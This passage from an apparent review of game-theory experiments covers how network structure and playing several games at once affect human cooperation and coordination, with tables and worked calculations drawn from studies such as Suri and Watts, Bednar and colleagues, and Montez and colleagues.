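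In 30 further groups, a computer played four of the 24 positions, called seeds, and always contributed either everything or nothing. The participants did not know this, and nearly all of them had exactly one seed as a neighbour. Other people contributed more when the seeds contributed everything and less when the seeds contributed nothing. The effect was not consistently larger on networks with many triangles. Triangles made people's contributions more alike, which raised contributions near a seed that gave everything but lowered them near one that gave nothing. Suri and Watts conclude that these two effects cancel out, which would explain why the shape of the network made no difference.

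For each extra point that the generous seeds contributed, the 20 people together contributed between 0.8 and 1.4 points more, depending on the network. Paying a few people to contribute could therefore bring in a similar amount from the others, although this estimate comes from only 13 groups.

Suri and Watts then placed the four generous seeds in two adjacent pairs. People next to two seeds contributed more than people next to none, but less than people next to one. One possible reason is that generous neighbours also make it more tempting to contribute nothing. People two steps away from the seeds contributed slightly less than people in the same positions did without seeds. Generosity therefore did not spread beyond direct neighbours, and seeds would have the most effect if placed far apart.

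This result appears to conflict with a claim by James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis that cooperation spreads to people three steps away. They reanalysed an experiment in which people joined new groups after every round. In such data, someone's influence on others is hard to separate from people's tendency to continue what they were doing.

Suri and Watts suggest that behaviour should spread further in coordination games than in public goods games. When one player in a coordination game changes action, a neighbour may gain by doing the same, and that neighbour's own neighbours may then gain by changing too. In a public goods game, nobody earns more in a round by copying a generous neighbour.

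### Stag hunts on different networks

In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, Berninghaus and colleagues compared stag hunts in closed groups, where a player's neighbours are all neighbours of one another, with stag hunts on rings and lattices. People on a ring chose the payoff-dominant action less often than people in closed groups, which fits Ellison's finding that the risk-dominant action spreads easily on a ring. The number of neighbours on the ring had no lasting effect.

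People on a lattice chose the payoff-dominant action even less often than people on a ring with the same number of neighbours. One would expect the opposite from Morris's contagion thresholds, but these apply to an action that starts in a small group, and in an experiment both actions may be common from the start.

In a similar experiment by Kene Boun My and colleagues, people on a ring of eight settled on the risk-dominant action more often than people in a fully connected group. But many rings ended up with the payoff-dominant action, which most people had chosen in the first round.

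Antonioni and colleagues compared networks that resemble communities with random networks. Four groups of 20 people took part, and everyone had five neighbours. In the community networks, people formed four cliques of five, and each person had four neighbours inside the clique and one outside. Each group played 30 rounds on each of four networks, two of each type. Two stag hunters earned 5 each and two hare hunters earned 3 each. If their choices differed, the hare hunter earned 4 and the stag hunter 1. These payoffs are equivalent to Cassar's.

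At least 80 per cent of participants hunted stag in the first round, and soon nearly everyone did. The type of network made no significant difference to the share of stag hunters. In two of the eight games on clique networks, some cliques hunted hare while others hunted stag, as one would expect from Morris's work on cohesive groups.

The researchers had simulated the same networks with players who always chose the best response. If 85 per cent hunted stag at the start, these simulations predicted about 31 per cent fewer stag hunters on the random network than on the clique network. When the simulated players instead followed the rule people used in the experiment, the difference disappeared.

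The original prediction was also very sensitive to the starting share of stag hunters. With these payoffs, a player with five neighbours needs at least four of them to hunt stag. If 85 per cent of people hunt stag and their positions are random, 84 per cent of players have that many stag-hunting neighbours, so the share begins to fall. If 90 per cent hunt stag, 92 per cent of players have that many, and the share rises. Antonioni and colleagues also report simulations in which everyone on the random network usually came to hunt stag when only 80 per cent did so at the start, which is hard to reconcile with their main prediction.

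### Coordination when people want different outcomes

Network shape had a much clearer effect in an experiment by Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019), *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*. The 240 participants played in groups of 20 and chose between blue and yellow. When two neighbours chose the same colour, each earned 10 points if they preferred that colour and 8 if they did not. Neighbours who chose different colours earned nothing. Half of each group preferred blue and half preferred yellow, so, unlike in a stag hunt, neither outcome was better for everyone.

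Each group played 20 rounds on a random network, a clustered network and a centralised network with a few hubs. The researchers compared the choices with a learning model in which players gradually shift towards the action that would have been best in the previous round.

| Network | Usual result | Late choices that the model predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Half of the groups had not settled after 20 rounds | 59% |
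| Clustered | Different colours in different parts of the network | 76% |
| Centralised | Nearly everyone chose the same colour | 96% |

A random guess would be right half of the time, so the model was of little use on the random network. On the centralised network, the hubs' preferences usually determined the outcome, but two of the 12 groups settled on the opposite colour to the model's prediction. The experiment used only one network of each type, so it is hard to know which of the networks' features mattered.

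More recent experiments also examine how people reach agreement. In *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus* (2024), groups of 16 had to agree on a colour, but two factions preferred different colours. They did not reach consensus more easily when the factions' leaders were closer together on the network. In *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions* (2026), 1,040 people earned money by producing the same hashtag or name as their network neighbours. Some had four neighbours, while others were connected to everyone in their group.

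Unequal networks can also promote fairness if people who value it strongly occupy the hubs. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The researchers first identified responders with strong preferences for fairness. Fair offers became more common when these people had many neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had instead assigned people to positions at random.

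### How people decide

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that a student's own last action and the number of neighbours who had cooperated predicted what the student would do next. Differences in payoff did not, even though students could see their neighbours' payoffs. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected responded little to their neighbours and were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when more neighbours had. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Some students cooperated or defected most of the time regardless of what others did.

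The shape of the network matters little if people act this way. For example, suppose that everyone cooperates with a probability of 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the last round. If all players have the same number of neighbours, each player counts equally often as someone's neighbour, so the average of these shares is the population's share of cooperators, x. Cooperation settles where x = 0.2 + 0.4x, which is one third, however the links are arranged.

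The network can affect cooperation slightly when people's responses to their neighbours depend on their mood, meaning whether they themselves cooperated in the last round. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that people who cooperated in the last round do so again with probability 0.4 + 0.3s, where s is the share of their neighbours who cooperated, while people who defected cooperate with probability 0.2. If cooperators and defectors have equally cooperative neighbours, about 28 per cent of people end up cooperating. If the share of cooperating neighbours is 20 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors, about 30 per cent do. Clustering adds little here because people respond only moderately to their neighbours. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) likewise notes that people's cooperation in these experiments depended only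 weakly on their neighbours, and uses this to predict the level of cooperation on any network.

People may ignore their neighbours' payoffs and still respond to the payoffs of the game. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1 per cent of the time when b/c was at or below the number of neighbours, compared with 5.1 per cent when it was above. The researchers suggest an explanation that does not involve copying, which is that one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours. With four neighbours and b = 60, for example, a cooperator pays 40 points and gets 60 back from one cooperating neighbour. People who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would then follow the b/c rule without comparing themselves with anyone.

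This cannot be the full explanation, because cooperation also declined among Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' students, who could never lose points by cooperating. Another possible explanation is that players learn from experience. In the simulations of *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, players learn from their own payoffs and do not copy others. A fixed network with two neighbours per player increased cooperation when b/c was 6 but not when it was 2, as in the experiments. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) models players who sometimes learn by trial and error and sometimes imitate their neighbours.

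In coordination games, best response describes people's behaviour better, though not perfectly. Broere and colleagues cite an experiment on rings in which 96 per cent of decisions were best responses to the previous round. In Antonioni and colleagues' stag hunt, the probability of hunting stag rose gradually with the share of neighbours who did so, whereas people who always chose the best response would have switched abruptly once that share exceeded two thirds. People also tended to repeat their last action. They could not copy their most successful neighbour, because they did not see their neighbours' earnings. In Boun My and colleagues' experiment, imitation fitted behaviour on the ring better than best response did, while best response fitted behaviour in the fully connected groups.

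These findings weaken the case for applying models of payoff-based copying to people. Rand and colleagues' results agree with a threshold derived from such a model, but other rules can produce the same pattern. Support is weakest for models in which cooperation spreads because people copy a few very successful players, such as hubs or players with a favourable payoff matrix. Such models may still suit organisms whose payoffs determine how many offspring they have.

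### When people can choose their neighbours

Letting people change their network can help cooperation more than choosing its shape in advance. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) let participants make and break links. Cooperation remained high when participants could do this often, because they dropped defectors and formed links with cooperators, but it failed when they could do so only rarely. This resembles Skyrms and Pemantle's result that stag hunters benefit if they can find one another quickly enough.

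People also influence each other differently when links can change. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that selfishness still spread between neighbours in changing networks, but that whether people started cooperating did not depend on what their neighbours did. They suggest that people surrounded by defectors may cooperate to attract new partners. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (2026) examines how the time people take to decide relates to their later choices in these public goods games.

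### Small networks and short runs

Most of these networks had between 8 and 24 players. In Suri and Watts's connected networks, the average distance between two people was at most about 2.5 steps, so a group of cooperators had little room to grow before it met defectors on every side. The death-birth threshold for b/c also depends on population size. When each person has five neighbours, it is close to 5 in a very large population but 7.9 in a connected network of 24. An experiment with 24 people can therefore fail to produce cooperation at a ratio that would be sufficient in a large population.

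The experiments lasted between 10 and about 80 rounds, which is too short to test the long-run theory of coordination. Simulations often run for 10,000 rounds or more. The number of rounds can also affect behaviour. Suri and Watts's participants knew there would be ten, so some of the decline in contributions may reflect the approaching end. Rand and colleagues did not tell their online participants how many rounds to expect.

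Larger networks, such as Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' lattice, give clusters more room to form but leave less money for repeating the experiment. The people in a group influence one another, so the number of independent observations is closer to the number of groups than to the number of people.

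## Experiments with people playing several games

Participants in the network experiments played one game at a time. In models of parallel games, the games affect each other only through copying or deliberate retaliation. Experimenters can test this by having some people play only one game and others play it alongside a second game with separate payoffs. If the two sets of people play the first game differently, there is a behavioural spillover.

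### Four games, alone and in pairs

Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, ran such an experiment with 212 students at the University of Michigan. In each of four games, players chose between an action the researchers called selfish and an alternative, C, but they saw only neutral labels for the two actions.

| Game | Both choose C | One selfish, one C | Both selfish | Best for the pair over many rounds |
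|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Interest | 7 each | 9 and 2 | 10 each | Both always selfish |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7 each | 10 and 2 | 4 each | Both always C |
| Strong Alternation | 7 each | 14 and 4 | 5 each | Taking turns, for 9 each on average |
| Weak Alternation | 7 each | 11 and 4 | 5 each | Taking turns, for 7.5 each on average |

The last three games all have the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, but in the two alternation games, players who take turns being selfish earn more than players who always cooperate. Self Interest is a harmony game in which the action called "selfish" is the cooperative option.

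Forty-eight of the students played one game with one partner. The other 164 played two different games at once, each with a different partner. Everyone kept the same partners for at least 200 rounds, after which each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another.

When students played only Self Interest, both players were selfish in practically every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperated in 56 per cent of rounds, and in Strong Alternation, pairs took turns in 71 per cent. In Weak Alternation, pairs took turns in 36 per cent of rounds, both players cooperated in 33 per cent and both were selfish in 23 per cent.

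### Outcome entropy

Bednar and colleagues expected habits to pass from games with predictable outcomes to games with unpredictable ones. They ranked the games by outcome entropy, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the four ways a round can end, where p is the share of rounds that end in a given way.

Entropy is 0 if every round ends the same way, 1 if two outcomes each occur half the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1), and 2 if all four outcomes are equally common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcomes' shares were 55.7, 11.7, 14.8 and 17.8 per cent, so entropy was 0.47 + 0.36 + 0.41 + 0.44 = 1.68. Entropy was also 1.68 in Strong Alternation, but 0.02 in Self Interest and 1.98 in Weak Alternation.

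This measure ignores the order of outcomes, so a pair that takes turns perfectly has an entropy of 1 although its next move is easy to predict. It also pools the rounds of all pairs. When entropy was calculated separately for each pair, the six pairs that played only Weak Alternation averaged 1.09, slightly below the 1.15 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and well below the 1.57 for Strong Alternation. Weak Alternation therefore has the highest pooled entropy mainly because different pairs settled into different routines. Pooled entropy may reflect how obvious one solution to a game is more than how erratically people play it.

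### Habits that pass between games

The second game changed how people played the first:

| Outcome | Alongside one game | Alongside another game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in Weak Alternation | 31% with the Prisoner's Dilemma | 11% with Strong Alternation |
| Taking turns in Weak Alternation | 18% with the Prisoner's Dilemma | 37% with Strong Alternation |
| Both selfish in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 46% with Self Interest | 23% with Strong Alternation |
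| Taking turns in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 5% with Self Interest | 21% with Strong Alternation |

In each row, people did more of what worked in their other game, although they played that game with someone else. Only six groups of four played each combination, so the evidence for any single row is limited. The first difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but chance is a more plausible explanation for the other three (p = 0.10 to 0.12). In the version published in 2012, Bednar and colleagues conclude that common strategies in low-entropy games are more likely to appear in high-entropy games, but not the reverse.

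Across the three games other than Self Interest, pairs also reached the best outcome less often when they played two games (36 per cent of rounds) than when they played one (54 per cent). Bednar and colleagues attribute part of this difference to mental effort, arguing that Self Interest is so easy that people can concentrate on the other game and do better at it.

Their figures support this only for Weak Alternation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players achieved 73 per cent of the possible gain in joint payoff when it was the only game they played, 64 per cent when they played it alongside Strong Alternation, 54 per cent alongside Weak Alternation and 51.5 per cent alongside Self Interest. Combinations that included Self Interest had high average payoffs largely because people played Self Interest almost perfectly.

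The experiment followed a computer model that Jenna Bednar and Scott Page published in 2007. In that model, artificial players, or agents, with simple learning rules played up to six two-player games, and the four games in the experiment are variants of these. Agents could find a good solution when they played a single game, but those that played several often developed one routine and used it in all of them, even where another would have earned a higher payoff. The games affected each other especially strongly in combinations that exceeded the agents' capacity to play each game well.

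The students' behaviour resembles the agents', but it does not show that they used a single routine. Bednar and colleagues compared the students' choices with 29 simple strategies. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, matched 84 per cent of choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma when students played it alone and 91 per cent when they played it alongside the Self Interest game. Two players who use tit-for-tat can cooperate forever, be selfish forever or take turns forever, depending on their first moves. People in different combinations of games may therefore have used the same strategy but made different first moves.

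### Games played one after the other

When two games start together, it is hard to tell which one influences the other. Liu, Bednar and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games* by introducing the second game later. Each participant first played the same game with two partners for 100 rounds. They then switched to a new game with one partner and continued the old game with the other.

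In combinations of the Prisoner's Dilemma and alternation games, participants applied strategies from the old game to the new one, so experience can determine the direction of a spillover. Liu and colleagues also found that people who played Self Interest, as either the old or the new game, reached the best outcome in the other game more often than the control groups did. This supports the idea that people have more attention for a harder game when the other is easy, and it differs from the earlier result for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

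The order in which people play games also affects coordination. In a minimum-effort game, the payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, as when a team cannot finish until its slowest member does. In a median-effort game, it depends on the middle effort. Suppose five people each choose an effort from 1 to 7. In the minimum game, each earns twice the lowest effort minus their own effort. In the median game, each earns the median effort minus the distance between their own effort and the median.

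| Choices | Payoffs in the minimum game | Payoffs in the median game |
|---|---|---|
| All choose 7 | 7 each | 7 each |
| Four choose 7 and one chooses 1 | −5 for the four, 1 for the other | 7 for the four, 1 for the other |
| All choose 1 | 1 each | 1 each |

In both games, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort, and everyone does best when all choose 7. But choosing 7 is much riskier in the minimum game, because one cautious person who chooses a low effort can greatly reduce everyone else's payoff.

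Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta (2011), in *Behavioral Spillovers in Coordination Games*, found that groups that had coordinated on the best outcome in a median game did better in a minimum game played afterwards. The effect persisted but was weaker when people changed groups between the games. Failure in the minimum game did not carry over to a later median game. In an earlier summary of the experiment, Cason and colleagues reported no spillover when people played the two games at the same time.

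People who stay in the same group have good reason to expect high effort again, so the effect there could come from what they have learned about each other. The weaker effect in new groups must come from something more general, such as a habit or greater optimism about people. Either could help a population with two stable outcomes reach the better one. The replicator equation for parallel games leaves out this effect because players in that model begin each game with a fixed strategy.

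### Public goods alongside competition

*Simultaneous Decision-Making in Competitive and Cooperative Environments* (Savikhin and Sheremeta, 2012) reports an experiment that combined a public goods game with a contest, which rewarded competition. The participants were 120 students in fixed groups of four. Some played only the public goods game, others only the contest, and the rest played both with the same group. In each of 20 rounds, a player received 80 tokens for each game. Every token contributed to the public good returned 0.4 to each member of the group, so r was 1.6. In the contest, players bid for a prize of 80 tokens, and each player's chance of winning was their share of all the bids.

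The group as a whole does best if nobody bids, because it wins the same prize whatever it spends. The equilibrium bid for players who care only about their average earnings is 15. People usually bid more than this, and they did here:

| Average per player | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, public goods game only | 36.7 | 12.6 |
| Contribution, both games | 35.6 | 11.5 |
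| Bid, contest only | 36.5 | 33.7 |
| Bid, both games | 31.5 | 24.4 |

Playing the public goods game reduced bids in the contest, especially in later rounds, but the contest made no clear difference to contributions. Savikhin and Sheremeta attribute this asymmetry to the greater uncertainty of the contest, where even a good bid often loses. They also found that people adjusted their contributions to what the group had contributed in the previous round, but did not do the same with their bids. The group's earlier contributions gave people a strong guide to behaviour in the public goods game, which left less room for the contest to influence them. However, with only ten groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on contributions.

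Competition may still harm cooperation in other settings. Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan combined a market with a public good that required a minimum total contribution. According to Bednar and colleagues, people cooperated less on the public good when they also competed in the market. The public good in the contest experiment had no such minimum, so the difference in results may come from the public good as well as from the type of competition.

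### Two public goods at once

Playing a second game does not always change how people play. Armin Falk, Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter had participants play two identical public goods games or two identical coordination games, each with a different group. According to Savikhin and Sheremeta, these participants behaved no differently from people who played one game. In the public goods games, a person's contributions to a group depended on what its other members contributed, but not on contributions in the person's other group.

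The unchanged average is weak evidence against habits, because a habit learned in one of two identical games would also suit the other. The lack of influence between groups is stronger evidence, because if people had carried generosity or distrust from one group to the other, contributions in the first should have affected those in the second. The result also suggests that a second game does not always overload people, at least when both games have the same rules.

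In contrast, Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues (2015) found that participants did not treat two identical games as separate. The participants sat in a circle, and each shared one public good with the neighbour on the left and another with the neighbour on the right. Identical games can therefore influence each other in some settings.

In both public goods experiments with separate budgets, contributing to one game did not leave a person with less for the other. McCarter, Samek and Sheremeta (2014), in *Divided Loyalists Or Conditional Cooperators?*, gave each of 104 students a single budget of 160 tokens per round for two public goods games. Some students played both games with the same three people, and others played each game with a different group. As in the contest experiment, groups had four members and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member.

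Students who played two games with different groups contributed an average of 17.7 tokens to each public good, compared with 11.3 for students who played both games with the same group. The researchers attribute the 57 per cent difference to people moving their contributions to whichever group had been more generous. When one group had contributed more in the previous round, students with different groups gave it more than twice as much as they gave the other group. Students with the same group in both games shifted their contributions much less.

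This resembles the experiments and models in which people choose their partners, except that here nobody had to leave a group. Students with different groups still contributed only 22 per cent of their budget in total. The experiment had no condition with a single public good, so it cannot show whether having two raises or lowers contributions. The evidence for the difference is also weaker than the number of students suggests, because there were only four sessions with different groups, and everyone in such a session could influence everyone else indirectly.

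A shared budget also links games in a way that most models of parallel games leave out. If contributing to one game leaves a player less to contribute to another, the actions available in one game depend on what the player does in the other, even if the player's total payoff is still the sum of the payoffs from each game.

### Repeated games with the same partner

Calculations for repeated games predict that people can sustain more cooperation if they have the same partner in two different games, because they can respond in both games to a defection in either. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues tested this with 436 students in Lausanne in *Multigame contact and cooperation* (2021). Each student played two prisoner's dilemmas at once, with one partner in both or a different partner in each. Both games had R = 135, S = 45 and P = 60, but T was 144 in the easier game and 216 in the harder one.

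Suppose a partner responds to any defection by defecting forever. In the harder game, a defector gains 81 once and then loses 75 in every later round, so cooperation can last only if the chance of another round is at least 81/(81 + 75), or 52 per cent. In the easier game, the defector gains 9 once, so the required chance is 11 per cent. If the partner responds by defecting in both games, a player who defects in both gains 90 once and then loses 150 per round, so the required chance is 37.5 per cent.

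The critical test used a 50 per cent chance of another round after the first three. At this level, players who play both games with the same partner can sustain cooperation in both games in equilibrium, but those who play each game with a different partner can sustain it only in the easier game. The researchers also tested chances of 10 and 90 per cent. They found no consistent difference in average cooperation between having one partner and having different partners at any of the three levels.

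Many students did link the games. Among students who had cooperated in both games and then met a defection in one of them, 25 per cent of those with the same partner in both games responded by defecting in both, compared with 15 per cent of those with different partners. Students with the same partner were also more likely to forgive completely and cooperate in both games (30 per cent, compared with 17 per cent). The most common response in both conditions was to cooperate in one game and defect in the other.

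Montez and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 128 students, who played the harder game first in each round and learned the result before playing the easier one. A partner could now respond to defection in the same round. Defecting in the harder game still gained 81, but risked an immediate loss of 75 in the easier game. In theory, this lowers the threshold for cooperation in both games from 37.5 to about 6 per cent.

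With one partner, cooperation in the harder game was 59 per cent, compared with 42 per cent when students chose in both games simultaneously. It was also higher than with different partners. Overall cooperation, however, was 60 per cent with one partner and 57 per cent with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outcomes show why the average barely changed:

| Both players cooperated in | Simultaneous, one partner | Simultaneous, two partners | Harder game first, one partner | Harder game first, two partners |
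|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| Only the easier game | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| Only the harder game | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

Playing both games with the same partner made cooperation in both more common, but cooperation in only one rarer. After cooperation failed in the harder game, pairs often stopped cooperating in the easier one too. This would not happen if both players followed the best available equilibrium, in which the threat of retaliation prevents defection, so nobody has to retaliate.

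Unlike the experiments above, the one in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) included a condition in which people played a single game. The 316 students played donation games for at least 20 rounds. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 4 points in the high-benefit game and 3 in the low-benefit game.

| Average cooperation | One game only | Two games, same partner | Two games, different partners |
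|---|---|---|---|
| High-benefit game | 78.6% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| Low-benefit game | 70.3% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

Playing two games reduced cooperation, and having the same partner in both games did not restore it. Students with the same partner again linked the games. In the high-benefit game, they cooperated about 90 per cent of the time if the partner had just cooperated in both games, but 65 per cent if the partner had cooperated only in that game. With different partners, the corresponding figures were 86 and 84 per cent.

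The results support the assumption in Donahue and colleagues' model that people respond across games when they have the same partner, but contradict its prediction that these responses increase cooperation. Rossetti and colleagues obtained the same prediction from a model in which players consider how another strategy would have done instead of copying others. In some versions of this model, spillovers could reduce cooperation with one partner below the level in a single game. Narrow bracketing, in which players change their strategy in one game without considering the effect on the other, could also do this.

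The experiment cannot show which version is right. Cooperation was already lower in the first round of the two-game conditions, before anyone could respond to a defection, so retaliation cannot be the whole explanation. The students may have seen two simultaneous games as a different situation from the start.

Linking games may be even less useful when one of them requires coordination. In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2025), people played a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt in every round. Having the same partner in both games could reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and coordination in the stag hunt, and it lowered payoffs. Many people punished a defection only in the game where it occurred, which was too little to deter others. People also occasionally punished across games, which disrupted coordination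 in the stag hunt. Donahue and colleagues' simulations had shown a similar but small loss in coordination games.

### Mental effort, habits and beliefs

In Bednar and colleagues' experiment, both players were selfish in the Prisoner's Dilemma least often when they also played Strong Alternation and most often when they also played Self Interest. A tendency to repeat behaviour from the other game would explain this, but it is hard to explain by mental effort alone. If effort were the main cause of spillovers, people should play worse alongside a demanding game, whatever behaviour that game encourages, and Strong Alternation was the slowest game. Students who played only one game took 2.7 seconds per round in Strong Alternation, 1.2 in Weak Alternation and 0.6 in Self Interest.

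It is also unclear how greater effort should affect behaviour. In *Cognitive load and strategic sophistication* (Allred, Duffy and Smith, 2014), participants had to remember an easy or a difficult number while playing. The extra load affected their play in a more complicated way than simply making it less strategic. A general loss of attention may still contribute to the lower cooperation that Rossetti and colleagues found, since cooperation was lower with both the same and different partners.

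Experiments in which people move from repeated games to games played only once also support the role of habits. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an experiment by Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand. Participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas whose length either favoured cooperation or made it unsustainable. They then played a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another who has no say. Participants whose earlier games had favoured cooperation gave more.

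Expectations about a partner's behaviour cannot easily explain the difference, because a person who gives money in a dictator game does not need to predict what the recipient will do. Peysakhovich and Rand suggest that people develop rules of thumb that work well in familiar situations and then apply them in situations where they do not. *Spillover modes in multiplex games* reports that several other experiments also found more cooperation in one-shot games after people had played repeated games that favoured it.

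People may also combine what they have learned in different games into a single belief. Suppose someone plays two stag hunts equally often. In the first, a hare is worth 0.6 and 80 per cent of partners hunt stag. In the second, a hare is worth 0.3 and 20 per cent hunt stag. A player with a separate belief for each game should hunt stag in the first and hare in the second. A player who knows only that half of all partners hunt stag will do the opposite, because 0.5 is less than 0.6 but more than 0.3. A habit, by contrast, would lead to the same action in both games.

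Steffen Huck, Philippe Jehiel and Tom Rutter tested this idea in 2011. Their participants played one of two games in each round and sometimes saw only their opponents' behavior combined across both games. According to Savikhin and Sheremeta, learning carried over between the games when separate information about each game was not readily available. Pooled beliefs are a less likely explanation for Bednar and colleagues' results, because their participants could see their partners' earlier decisions throughout the experiment. Those participants could still have based their first moves on a general expectation.

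### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The largest body of field evidence on linked games concerns firms that compete in several markets. Montez and colleagues list studies of cement, telecommunications, hotels, airlines, hospitals and banking that are consistent with weaker competition when the same firms meet in many markets. The theory of linked games predicts this, but firms do not end up in the same markets by chance. Large firms, for example, may meet in more markets and might also charge higher prices even if they met in only one.

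Laboratory experiments on markets avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. Montez and colleagues cite several that found more collusion when the same firms met in more than one market, one that found no effect and one that found less collusion. Many of these experiments did not tell participants how likely another round was, so they are poor tests of a theory that depends on that probability.

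Bednar and colleagues suggest that spillovers could also explain why the same institution works well in one place and badly in another. They cite Robert Putnam's finding that the same reform had very different results in northern and southern Italy. People in the two regions may have learned different habits from the games they already played and brought those habits to the new institution. But the regions also differed in other ways, including how much people trusted one another, so we can't conclude from the comparison that habits were the cause.

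### Differences between people

The calculations for parallel games are simplest when players' strategies in different games are independent. *Coordination and Cooperation* reports evidence against this independence. People who hunted stag in a simple stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated games, probably because trying to cooperate in a repeated game carries the same risk as hunting stag.

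Savikhin and Sheremeta found a weaker connection. In the first five rounds, people who contributed more to the public good tended to bid less in the contest (a correlation of −0.27), but this pattern disappeared by the end as people adapted to their groups. If confusion explained both high contributions and high bids, the same people should have made both, so the researchers attribute the early pattern to differences in how much people care about others.

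The experiments suggest that real populations may often start with linked strategies, but they do not show that these strategies spread because people copy everything a high earner does. Most participants responded to fixed partners and could not compare players' total earnings across a population.
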